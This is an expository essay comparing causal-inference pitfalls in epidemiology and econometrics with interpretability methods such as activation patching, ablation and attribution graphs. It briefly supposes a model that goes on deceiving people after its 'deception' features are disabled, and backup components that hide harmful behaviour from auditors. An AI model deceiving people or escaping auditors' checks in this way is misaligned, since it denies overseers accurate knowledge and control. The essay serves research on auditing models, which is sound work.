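Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. A layer might predict refusal only because both depend on some other property of the prompt that earlier layers detect. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe detected a concept accurately, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behavior. They argue that researchers often make claims on a higher rung than their evidence supports. For instance, the evidence for a feature's label usually comes only from the bottom rung, yet people take the label to describe what the feature does.

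On the top rung, a researcher who reruns a prompt with one activation changed directly observes the counterfactual for that change, but Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about untried changes largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. These positions are compatible, because the researcher knows exactly which number changed but may not know what the change meant. If every positive review in the data is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, patching between them cannot show whether a direction represents sentiment or topic.

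### States that no prompt produces

An experiment can also push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activity normally varies between 9 and 11, and later layers have adapted to an average of 10. Setting the neuron to 0 removes both the information it carries and the average that later layers depend on. The output may collapse because the average is missing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the information was essential.

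Setting the neuron to its average of 10 avoids this problem. Activation patching goes further by using a value from a real prompt. But a value that is normal for one neuron may be abnormal in combination with the values of the others. In the two-neuron network, a and b tend to rise together, so raising a alone can create a combination that the later layers never received in training. The network does respond to that combination as measured, but the response may not describe how the network produces its output in normal use.

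### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that subspace activation patching can produce a convincing but false explanation. This can happen in a network with three neurons. The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but if it were active, twice its value would be added to the output. The third copies the input and is added to the output. The output is therefore 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron).

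With an input of 1, the activities are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. A researcher tests a direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Their sum is 1 on the first run and 5 on the second, so patching that direction from the second run into the first adds 4 to the sum, or 2 to each neuron. The activities become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

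The patch has the effect the researcher would expect if this direction carried the input to the output, but the network normally uses only the third neuron. Patching the direction works because the first neuron supplies the information and the patch transfers it to the second, activating an otherwise dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real language models, including in a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

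Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the main method under criticism, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations could also meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated the method. A network may well spread one variable over several neurons, so a direction that mixes neurons isn't suspicious in itself. The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Either direction works for controlling the output of the three-neuron network, but someone who wants to monitor what the network is doing should ignore the second neuron, which is always 0 unless a researcher interferes.

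Patching each neuron separately settles the question for this network. Patching the first does not change the output. Neither does patching the second, because its activation is 0 on both runs. Patching the third alone gives an output of 5.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Many researchers hope to use causal experiments to find where a behaviour is located and then change it there. In 2022 Meng and colleagues did this with facts. They scrambled a model's representation of a name such as "Eiffel Tower" until the model could no longer name the city, then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brought back "Paris". Restoring the middle layers had the largest effect, and editing the weights there replaced facts with new ones.

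Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layers where restoring activity worked best for a fact had almost no relation to the layers where editing worked best. Edits often succeeded in layers where the first method suggested the fact was not stored, so a successful edit is not strong confirmation of where a fact is stored. Restoring activity shows that information at a location is enough to recover an answer, while editing shows that a change there is enough to override one. Makelov and colleagues proposed that some edits work through dormant pathways, which would explain why the two methods disagree.

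Earlier work had selected particular attention heads as the place where a model represents truthfulness, and had shown that editing them made its answers more truthful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched instead for the best possible edit at randomly chosen locations, and found that these edits could be as effective as retraining the whole model. An edit that works is still useful to a developer who only wants different behaviour, but it doesn't show an auditor that the behaviour was located there, or that disabling that location would remove it.

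Sparse autoencoders leave part of a network's activity unexplained (about 11% of the variation in the type that Gerasimov and colleagues mainly studied), so a circuit made only of named features may omit some of the activity that produces a behaviour. A model could keep deceiving people after researchers had disabled every feature labelled "deception", if some of the deception depended on the unexplained activity. The unexplained activity doesn't bias an experiment on a single feature, since researchers can hold it fixed while they change the feature.

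### Whether researchers state their assumptions

Economists still make causal mistakes, but they now expect anyone who claims a causal effect to state the assumptions behind it. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call for the same practice in research on neural networks. They list three assumptions for activation patching: that the chosen components include every causal route, that patching does not activate dormant routes, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. They ask researchers to state their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

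They also checked ten well-known papers, and none had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. In five, the researchers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim. Only two papers clearly distinguished them, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues. In a second check, two people working independently reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section.

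These counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, not at random, and one person coded them all. The larger check used titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract is very unlikely to contain a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost certain. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, which is not far above chance. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their sample can't show how common the problem is. They also did not count how often economists follow their own rule, so the audit can't show that economics does better.

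Their argument doesn't depend on the counts, though. Someone who reads that patching along the direction in the three-neuron network changed the output from 1 to 5 has no reason to doubt the explanation. If the researcher had also written "we assume that patching does not open a dormant pathway", the reader would know to ask what happens when each neuron is patched alone.

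## Which kind of effect is being measured

Even without confounding, two coefficients in the same regression can measure different kinds of effect. One may measure a total effect, which includes every route to the outcome, while another measures only a direct effect.

Epidemiologists call the confusion between these kinds of effect the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in a medical paper often lists all the coefficients from one regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking, and that both affect the risks of HIV and stroke. The study's researchers therefore fit a logistic regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age.

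The HIV coefficient is a total effect, because neither smoking nor age lies on a route from HIV to stroke. The smoking coefficient compares people with the same HIV status, so it leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. Suppose smoking has a direct effect of 3 percentage points on the risk of stroke and raises the risk of HIV by 10 points, and HIV raises the risk of stroke by 5 points. The total effect of smoking on the risk of stroke is then 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 points.

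Now suppose that chronic stress, which nobody measured, makes people smoke more and also causes strokes.

| Coefficient | Without the unmeasured cause | With the unmeasured cause |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect, still unbiased |
| Smoking | Direct effect, leaving out the route through HIV | Biased, because it includes part of the effect of stress |
| Age | Direct effect, leaving out the routes through smoking and HIV | Biased, because adjusting for smoking links age to stress |

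The HIV coefficient remains valid because stress affects infection only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. The age coefficient is not valid, for the same reason as in the birth-weight paradox. If people tend to smoke more as they get older, a young person who smokes as much as an old one is probably under more stress. All three coefficients look alike in the table, so a reader can't tell any of this from it. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial on causal diagrams, concludes that usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total effect.

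A coefficient can also match neither the direct nor the total effect. Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, simulated 1,000 observations in which a treatment raises an outcome by 1. A control variable raises the treatment by 1 and has no other effect on the outcome, so its direct effect is 0 and its total effect is 1. The control is also correlated with a second variable that does affect the outcome. When they left that second variable out, the regression estimated the treatment effect well, at 0.97, but gave the control a coefficient of 0.54, more than eight standard errors from zero. Adding the second variable reduced the control's coefficient to −0.02, close to its direct effect.

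### How much it matters and how often it happens

*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* measures the problem in 2,963,888 Californian births. The main regression estimated the total effect of preeclampsia, a high blood pressure disorder of pregnancy, on the risk of preterm birth, and also gave coefficients for a previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education. The estimate for a previous preterm birth was a direct effect, and a separate regression for its total effect gave a figure 10% higher. The risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% after adjustment for drug abuse, which the main regression had left out. A fall that large would turn a risk ratio of 1.3 into 1.0, or no effect. The estimate for education hardly changed. Reading these coefficients as total effects can therefore be a small or a serious mistake, and the researchers needed further regressions to find out which.

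Reviews in several fields suggest that the practice is common.

- In two leading management journals, Hünermund and Louw found that 340 of 724 papers with suitable regressions (47%) drew conclusions from the coefficients of control variables. Reviewers had sometimes asked them to do the same in their own papers.
- Akinkugbe, Simon and Brody (2021), in *A scoping review of Table 2 fallacy in the oral health literature*, counted the fallacy in 189 of 421 papers (45%).
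- Kohler, Class and Sawert (2024), in *Control variable selection in applied quantitative sociology*, judged that 59% of 95 papers misinterpreted such coefficients and that 61% did not clearly define the quantity they wanted to estimate.

These figures aren't directly comparable. The oral health review defined the fallacy as reporting the estimates together, which can be harmless if the text explains them. The management review counted papers that interpreted the coefficients but didn't show that each interpretation was wrong.

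Westreich and Greenland suggest either reporting only the main effect or fitting a separate regression for each total effect. In their example, the regression for smoking would leave out HIV, and the one for age would leave out both HIV and smoking. Hünermund and Louw advise researchers to drop the coefficients of control variables from their tables or move them to an appendix. If they are right, publishing more of a model's parameters can leave readers worse informed. But Westreich and Greenland acknowledge that the omitted numbers can be useful. Researchers who have no data on smoking may need its direct effect to judge how far their own estimates could be wrong.

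Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, defend full tables as descriptions of associations. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, such tables helped doctors see which patients tended to become seriously ill. This defence is reasonable if the text avoids phrases such as "protective factor", which suggest a cause. Westreich and Greenland worry that researchers may choose a simpler, less accurate model because its coefficients are easier to present.

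### Direct effects and removal in a network

Researchers must make the same distinction when they ask how much a component of a network matters. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The last step converts this total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component's own output adds to the logit of a particular answer, which is its direct effect. To measure its total effect, they ablate the component, let the later components recompute their outputs, and measure how much the logit changes.

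Researchers can measure both kinds of effect in a network. Westreich and Greenland point out that measuring the direct effect of age on stroke would require holding people's smoking and HIV status fixed as they get older, which would be unethical for smokers and impossible to guarantee for anyone. In a network, a few lines of code can hold every other component fixed.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and ran the rest of the model. For most prompts and layers, this replacement did less damage than the direct effect implied. The researchers had expected it to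 do at least as much, since later layers would also lose information they relied on.

Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some later layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Early layers, by contrast, had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they mainly prepare information for later layers. An auditor could not have ranked the layers reliably using only direct effects or only total effects.

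McGrath and colleagues use two tiny models to show why a total effect of zero is hard to interpret. In each, one part writes 5 to the output, and removing it leaves the output unchanged. In the first model, another part always cancels whatever the first part writes, so the output is 0 either way. In the second, a backup writes 5 if the first part is missing, so the output is 5 either way. If an output of 5 represents harmful behaviour, the first model is harmless, but the second stays harmful unless an auditor disables both parts together.

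An auditor who tests components one at a time could therefore dismiss both the main component and its backup as unimportant. Testing pairs would reveal this backup, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, and a behaviour may have more than one backup.

### How reliably networks compensate

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and looked for the same response, which they call self-repair. For one model, they used a million tokens from its own training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

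Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better with a head removed. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

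Part of the repair, perhaps 30%, comes from simple arithmetic. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by:

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

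Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 rather than −0.5. More than half of the head's direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component has changed what it does.

Cancellation also happens when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 in some cases. If two layers write outputs of equal size, −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, while also adding something of its own. Layers further apart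 did not oppose each other on average.

The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so the models had learned it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, a feature that an auditor finds at one layer may be gone by the next, and its direct effect would overstate its influence on the answer. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, the model behind several of the circuit studies described earlier, or in Microsoft's Phi models.

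### What the edges of an attribution graph measure

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affect one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in 2025, and the company used it to produce the example in which "Dallas" activates "Texas". The method replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the layer computes. It adds error terms for whatever the transcoders miss.

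For each prompt, they then freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from the others, and the number by which the model divides the residual stream. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms. Each edge is one of those contributions, a direct effect on the next feature's input that excludes routes through other features and any effect on attention.

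This can leave out much of a feature's effect. Suppose an attention head gives half its weight to the word "Dallas" and half to a word that carries no relevant signal. A "Texas" feature at "Dallas" contributes 4 to what the head reads there, and other features contribute 6. The head passes on 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 5, and the edge from the "Texas" feature is 0.5 × 4 = 2. But suppose the feature also draws the head's attention to "Dallas", and without it the weight there would fall to 0.1. Removing the feature would then leave 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, a drop of 4.4, more than twice the edge.

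Adding up all the paths through the graph includes effects that pass through other features, but attention stays frozen, so the answer in this example would still be 2. Researchers can check an edge by changing the feature in the original network and letting everything respond. That experiment measures a total effect, so its result may differ from the edge's weight even if both are correct.

### Odds ratios that change without confounding

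In logistic regression, adding a harmless variable can change another variable's coefficient. Suppose a randomised trial has two equal-sized groups of patients, and the outcome is recovery.

| Patients | Chance of recovery without treatment | Chance of recovery with treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Everyone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.44 |

In each group, treatment multiplies the odds of recovery by 9. Across all patients, the odds rise from 0.3/0.7 to 0.7/0.3, a factor of 5.44. Randomisation has put the same mix of patients in both arms, so there is no confounding. A logistic regression gives treatment a coefficient of 1.69 when it is the only predictor and 2.20 when the patient's group is also included, and both are correct.

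Statisticians call the odds ratio noncollapsible. The overall chances are plain averages of the chances in the two groups, but odds are not proportional to chances, so the odds ratio doesn't average in the same way. The difference in risk does average this way, and it is 0.4 in every row. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give a more extreme example, in which treatment multiplies the odds by 10 for every kind of patient but by only about 1.6 overall. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* reports that the gap between the within-group and overall odds ratios grows with the effects of both the treatment and the added variable, and disappears if either has no effect.

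A doctor who knows which group a patient belongs to can use the within-group odds ratio of 9, while a health service planning for everyone needs the overall odds ratio of 5.44. If the service applied the ratio of 9 to the overall recovery rate of 30% among untreated patients, it would predict that 79% of treated patients recover, but 70% do. Daniel and colleagues recommend an existing method for converting the within-group ratio into the overall one.

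Analysts can also mistake the change for evidence of confounding. Many adjust for a variable if adding it changes the coefficient. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* notes that this rule can lead them to adjust where there is no confounding.

Probes fitted by logistic regression have the same problem. The table could equally describe a probe that predicts whether a statement is false, with a feature that is either active or inactive in place of treatment and two topics in place of the two groups. If the feature is equally common in both topics, its weight rises from 1.69 to 2.20 when a researcher adds a neuron that tracks the topic to the probe's inputs, even though the network and the feature are unchanged. A feature's larger weight in one of two probes with different inputs therefore doesn't show that it matters more in that probe.

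### Reference categories and ablation baselines

When an input is a category, each coefficient compares one category with a reference category that the analyst chooses. Suppose the average risk index is 5 for borrowers who own their home, 8 for those who rent and 7 for those who live with their parents. The coefficient for living with parents is +2 if owners are the reference and −1 if renters are. The predictions are identical, but a reader could conclude from the first coefficient that living with parents is risky and from the second that it is safe.

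Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, argue that the choice of reference category matters, though it may look arbitrary, because it draws attention to some comparisons over others. They also warn that using a dominant group as the reference can make that group seem like the norm.

Anyone who ablates a component has to choose a value to replace its activity, and that value acts as a reference category. Suppose a neuron's activity is 8 on the current prompt, 5 on another prompt, and 10 on average over many prompts, and the neuron adds half of its activity to the output.

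| Ablation | New activity | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Mean | 10 | +1 |
| Resampled from the other prompt | 5 | −1.5 |

The neuron seems to support the output under zero and resampled ablation, but to oppose it under mean ablation. Zero ablation compares the current prompt with a state that may never occur. Mean ablation compares it with an average prompt, and resampled ablation with one real alternative prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each prompt because the results varied substantially from one to another.

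Rushing and Nanda found that the choice of ablation method matters in real models. They examined a head in the last layer of a small model on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation shrank the residual stream on about 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No later component could have compensated for the ablation, so the increase must have come from the final normalization dividing by a smaller number. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores for circuits are also sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

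A reader of the lender's table can change the reference from owners to renters by subtracting 3 from every category's effect. Ablation results usually can't be converted from one baseline to another this way, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the replacement. Someone who wants the result for a different baseline has to rerun the experiment.

### Logits and probabilities

Researchers also have to choose how to score the output. Suppose a model picks between two answers. On one kind of prompt it is undecided, and removing component A lowers the log-odds of the right answer from 0 to −1. On another kind it is nearly certain, and removing component B lowers them from 6 to 3. Removing B has the larger effect in log-odds, but removing A has the larger effect in probability, because it cuts the chance of the right answer from 50% to 27%, while removing B cuts it from 99.8% to 95.3%.

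Zhang and Nanda compared such scores in a 2023 study of activation patching. They found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer, and recommended using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers instead. One reason is that a probability close to zero has little room to fall. If patching in a component lowers the log-odds of the right answer from −5 to −7, its probability drops only from 0.7% to 0.1%, and the component looks unimportant.

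Whether to measure an effect in logits or probability depends on the purpose. Developers who want to know how often a model will give a dangerous answer care about probability, which may barely change even when the log-odds change a lot. A researcher looking for every component that affects the answer will learn more from logits.

### How much it helps to state the estimand

Many of these disagreements disappear when researchers state exactly what they are estimating. "This head matters for refusal" could refer to any of the quantities above. A better claim would be "On these 500 prompts, replacing this head's output with its average, and letting later layers respond, lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.2 on average." Anyone with the network and the prompts could check that number, and readers would know not to compare it with a direct effect of 0.5 from another study.

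Joshi and colleagues call for claims of this kind. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They inferred each claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", and they acknowledge that these may just be the field's usual vocabulary. Their result therefore shows how easily readers could misunderstand the papers, but not that half of the findings are wrong.

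Stating the estimand helps less in epidemiology. Labelling the smoking coefficient a "direct effect" corrects readers who took it for a total effect, but the coefficient is still biased if nobody measured stress. Researchers also need to know which variables could bias the estimate, and they often leave this unclear. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* found that only 4 of 84 reviews clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators (variables on the path from cause to outcome), and only 2 of the 84 drew a causal diagram.

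Researchers can usually calculate a precisely stated effect in a network for the prompts they have, because they can carry out the intervention it describes. But that effect may be the wrong one for the decision they need to make. An auditor who wants to stop a behaviour needs to know what happens after later layers have compensated for the intervention, while one who wants to monitor the behaviour needs to know which components produce it in normal use.

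## Whether an average hides opposite effects

An estimate can be causal and precisely stated yet describe hardly any of the cases it averages over. Suppose a lender texts its customers a reminder before each payment is due. Half are forgetful, and the reminder lowers their risk index by 2. The other half are irritated by it and start ignoring the lender's messages, which raises their index by 2. A randomised trial would correctly find an average effect of 0, and the lender would miss the chance to text only the forgetful customers.

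Here the opposite effects cancel out, but the average is still correct, and it would show a benefit if reminders helped every customer. Some widely used regressions don't guarantee this. They can give some of the effects a negative weight, so a policy that helps everyone can have a coefficient that implies harm.

### A policy adopted at different times

Economists often study policies that states or counties adopt in different years. The standard tool is a two-way fixed effects regression:

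outcome = group constant + period constant + β × policy + error

Here "policy" is 1 where the policy is in force and 0 elsewhere. The group constants absorb lasting differences between places, and the period constants absorb changes that affect every place, such as a recession. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy the outcome would have changed by the same amount everywhere. If the policy also has the same effect in every place and period, β estimates that effect. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, found this regression or a closely related one in 19% of the empirical papers published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012, excluding laboratory experiments.

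Their main example has two groups and three periods. Suppose the groups are two states that adopt a training programme. Without it, an employment index would have stayed at 10 in both states. The programme adds 1 to the index in its first period and 4 in its second.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (adopts in period 2) | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Late state (adopts in period 3) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

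With these data, β is the average of two comparisons. From period 1 to period 2, the early state rises by 1 and the late state doesn't change, so the difference is 1. From period 2 to period 3, the late state rises by 1 as it adopts the programme, while the early state rises by 3, so the difference is −2. The average of 1 and −2 is −0.5. The programme raised employment wherever it was in force, by 2 on average, but the coefficient implies that it reduced employment.

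The second comparison causes the error. The early state serves as the control there because its policy did not change between the two periods. That would be harmless if the programme's effect had not changed either, because the effect would disappear in the subtraction. But the effect grew from 1 to 4, and the regression treats that growth as a trend that the late state should have shared. Written in terms of the three effects, the coefficient is:

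β = ½ × (late state, period 3) + 1 × (early state, period 2) − ½ × (early state, period 3)

The weights add up to 1, so β would be right if all three effects were equal. With effects of 1, 1 and 4, β is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5.

An analyst can calculate these weights by regressing the policy variable on the group and period constants. For the early state in period 3, the prediction is the state's average (2/3) plus the period's average (1) minus the overall average (1/2), which is 7/6. The variable's actual value there is 1, its maximum, so the residual is −1/6. The other two residuals are 1/3 for the early state in period 2 and 1/6 for the late state in period 3. Dividing all three by their sum, 1/3, gives the weights −1/2, 1 and 1/2.

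Negative weights are therefore most likely for places that have had a policy for a long time, and for periods when most places have it. An analyst can't see these weights in the coefficient, but can calculate them before looking at any outcomes, using only the adoption dates and the number of people in each group.

### Negative weights in two published datasets

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille calculated the weights for a study of whether newspapers raised turnout in American presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. In a two-way fixed effects regression on the study's data, 4,161 of the 10,373 weights (40%) were negative, and the negative weights summed to −0.53. The coefficient implied that one more newspaper lowered turnout by 0.11 percentage points, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original study used a related regression on changes between elections,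 which implied an increase of 0.26 points. In that regression, 46% of the weights were negative.

Their own estimator compares places where the policy has just changed with places where it has stayed the same. By this estimate, a newspaper raised turnout by 0.43 points. However, the method measures the effect only at the time of the change. In the example with two states, it would correctly find an effect of 1 when the early state adopted the programme in period 2. It could not use period 3, when both states had the programme, so it would miss the later effect of 4.

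The number of negative weights is a poor guide to how much they matter. In data on union membership and wages, 196 of 1,016 weights were negative, but they added up to only −0.01. The regression still estimated a wage premium of about 11% for union members, while the new estimator gave about 4%, which was not clearly different from zero. Positive weights can also be unequal, so the regression may give more weight to workers who gain most from joining. Both estimates are open to doubt because workers who joined a union already had faster wage growth than others in the year before, which suggests that parallel trends did not hold.

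### One coefficient that absorbs another treatment's effect

Randomisation does not always prevent a similar problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, studied regressions with several treatments. They imagine two equally large schools that randomly assign pupils to a small class, a regular class with a teaching aide, or a regular class without one.

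| | Small class | Teaching aide | Neither | True effect of small class | True effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| School B | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The researcher regresses test scores on the two treatments and a constant for each school. Confounding is absent because assignment is random within each school and the regression adjusts for the school. The coefficient for small classes is −0.47, even though small classes have no effect on anyone.

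Working through the regression shows why. If pupils without an aide score 0 in both schools, the fitted formula is:

score = −0.11 − 0.47 × small class + 0.29 × aide + 0.64 × school B

The formula allows only one effect for aides, and the fitted value is 0.29, between the true effects of 0 and 1. To account for the high scores of pupils with aides in school B, the formula adds 0.64 to the predicted score of everyone there, which is too much for the school's pupils in small classes, who score 0. Nine in ten of all pupils in small classes attend school B, so the best fit gives small classes a negative coefficient, which lowers the prediction for those in school B to 0.06. That prediction is nearly right, but the small-class coefficient is mostly a correction for how the formula handles aides.

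Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this contamination bias and distinguish it from the problem in the two states, where the regression combined the effects of one policy with the wrong weights. In contamination bias, the effects of a different treatment enter the coefficient, with weights that average to zero. The bias disappears if aides work equally well in both schools, or if both schools assign pupils in the same proportions. Researchers can also avoid it by letting the effects differ between schools, or by excluding pupils with aides when they estimate the effect of small classes.

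The schools in the example resemble those in Project STAR, a real experiment that randomly assigned kindergarten pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to the same three kinds of class. The bias there was small. The coefficient for small classes was 5.31 percentile points, of which contamination accounted for 0.155, less than its own standard error. The effect of an aide varied between schools with a standard deviation of about 9 points, but the bias stayed small because the proportions of pupils in each kind of class varied only moderately, and the schools where aides helped most were not consistently the ones with large weights. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rearranged the effects among the schools to make the bias as large as possible, it was still only about 1.7 points.

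They also reanalysed eight other studies. Across all nine, including Project STAR, they found no evidence of contamination in the six experiments but meaningful contamination in two of the three observational studies. All three observational studies compared racial groups. Experimenters usually keep the chance of each treatment similar across sites, while the racial mix can vary widely between neighbourhoods or schools.

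### How often better methods change the answer

The example with two states shows that a coefficient can have the wrong sign, but not that this happens often. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, checked for such cases in studies from three leading political science journals. They reproduced the main result of 49 of the 64 studies from 2017 to 2023 that used two-way fixed effects with a policy that was either present or absent.

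They reanalysed all 49 studies with an imputation estimator, which estimates the group and period constants only from observations without the policy. It uses these constants to predict what would have happened without the policy in the places that had it, then averages the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes. The new estimate had the same sign as the original in every study. The typical ratio of the new estimate to the original was close to 1, but individual ratios ranged from a quarter to more than two. The number of studies with a statistically insignificant result rose from 1 to 12, partly because the new estimates were less precise.

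Chiu and colleagues could apply several more estimators to 11 studies of policies that places adopted at different times and then kept. In three of these studies, at least one estimator gave the opposite sign from the original result. In two of them, the effects were tiny and could easily have been due to chance. In the third, the opposite effect was much larger than the original, and one estimate of it was statistically significant.

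The parallel-trends assumption was a bigger concern. In at least six of the 49 studies, the trends had clearly differed before the policy began. Chiu and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the assumption in 42 studies with enough earlier data. They allowed for the difference in trends just before the policy and let it shift in each later period by up to half the largest shift seen beforehand. They could still rule out an effect of zero in only eight studies. They stress that the other results may well be right, but the studies had too little data to show it.

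In this sample, negative weights rarely reversed a conclusion. They might have done so more often in the 15 studies that could not be reproduced, and the sample excluded treatments that vary in amount, such as the number of newspapers in a county. Still, an auditor with limited time would learn more by checking whether the trends were parallel than by counting negative weights.

### Averages over prompts and positions

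In neural networks, too, researchers usually score a component by its average effect over many prompts, and they often add up its effects at every token position in a prompt. They choose the weights in these averages and normally make them equal, so a component that supports an answer on every prompt can't get a negative average score. The circuit studies below describe opposite effects cancelling out and other problems with averaging, but no exact counterpart of negative weighting.

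A researcher studying a neural network could run into contamination bias by using regression instead of experiments. Suppose three features never occur together, and their frequencies and effects differ between two kinds of prompt. Regressing the output on two of the features, with a constant for each kind of prompt, would involve the same arithmetic as the example of the two schools. Changing each feature directly avoids this bias.

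Ordinary cancellation can still mislead. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, examined the automatic methods that researchers use to find circuits. These methods score every connection between components and keep those with the highest scores, commonly after adding up the scores from all positions. Suppose three connections have these effects on an answer:

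| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plain sum ranks A last, although A has two large effects. Summing the absolute values ranks A first but still ranks B above C, because B's small effects at many positions add up to more than C's large effect at one.

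Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 on the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. When they summed the sizes of each connection's scores across positions, so that opposite signs no longer cancelled, 17% of the top 1% of connections changed. Repeating the same method on different parts of the data changed only about 4%. Using the largest size instead of the sum also changed about 17%. An auditor who relied on either ranking alone would therefore miss about a sixth of the top connections in the other.

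Haklay and colleagues scored each position separately and, on the task of completing a sentence with a later year, matched the faithfulness of the usual circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They also had a language model label the parts of each prompt by role, because positions are hard to compare when prompts differ in length. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a sentence about how long something lasted. This method still averages signed scores over prompts, so a connection that supports the answer on half the prompts and opposes it on the other half could score close to zero.

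### What a faithfulness score averages over

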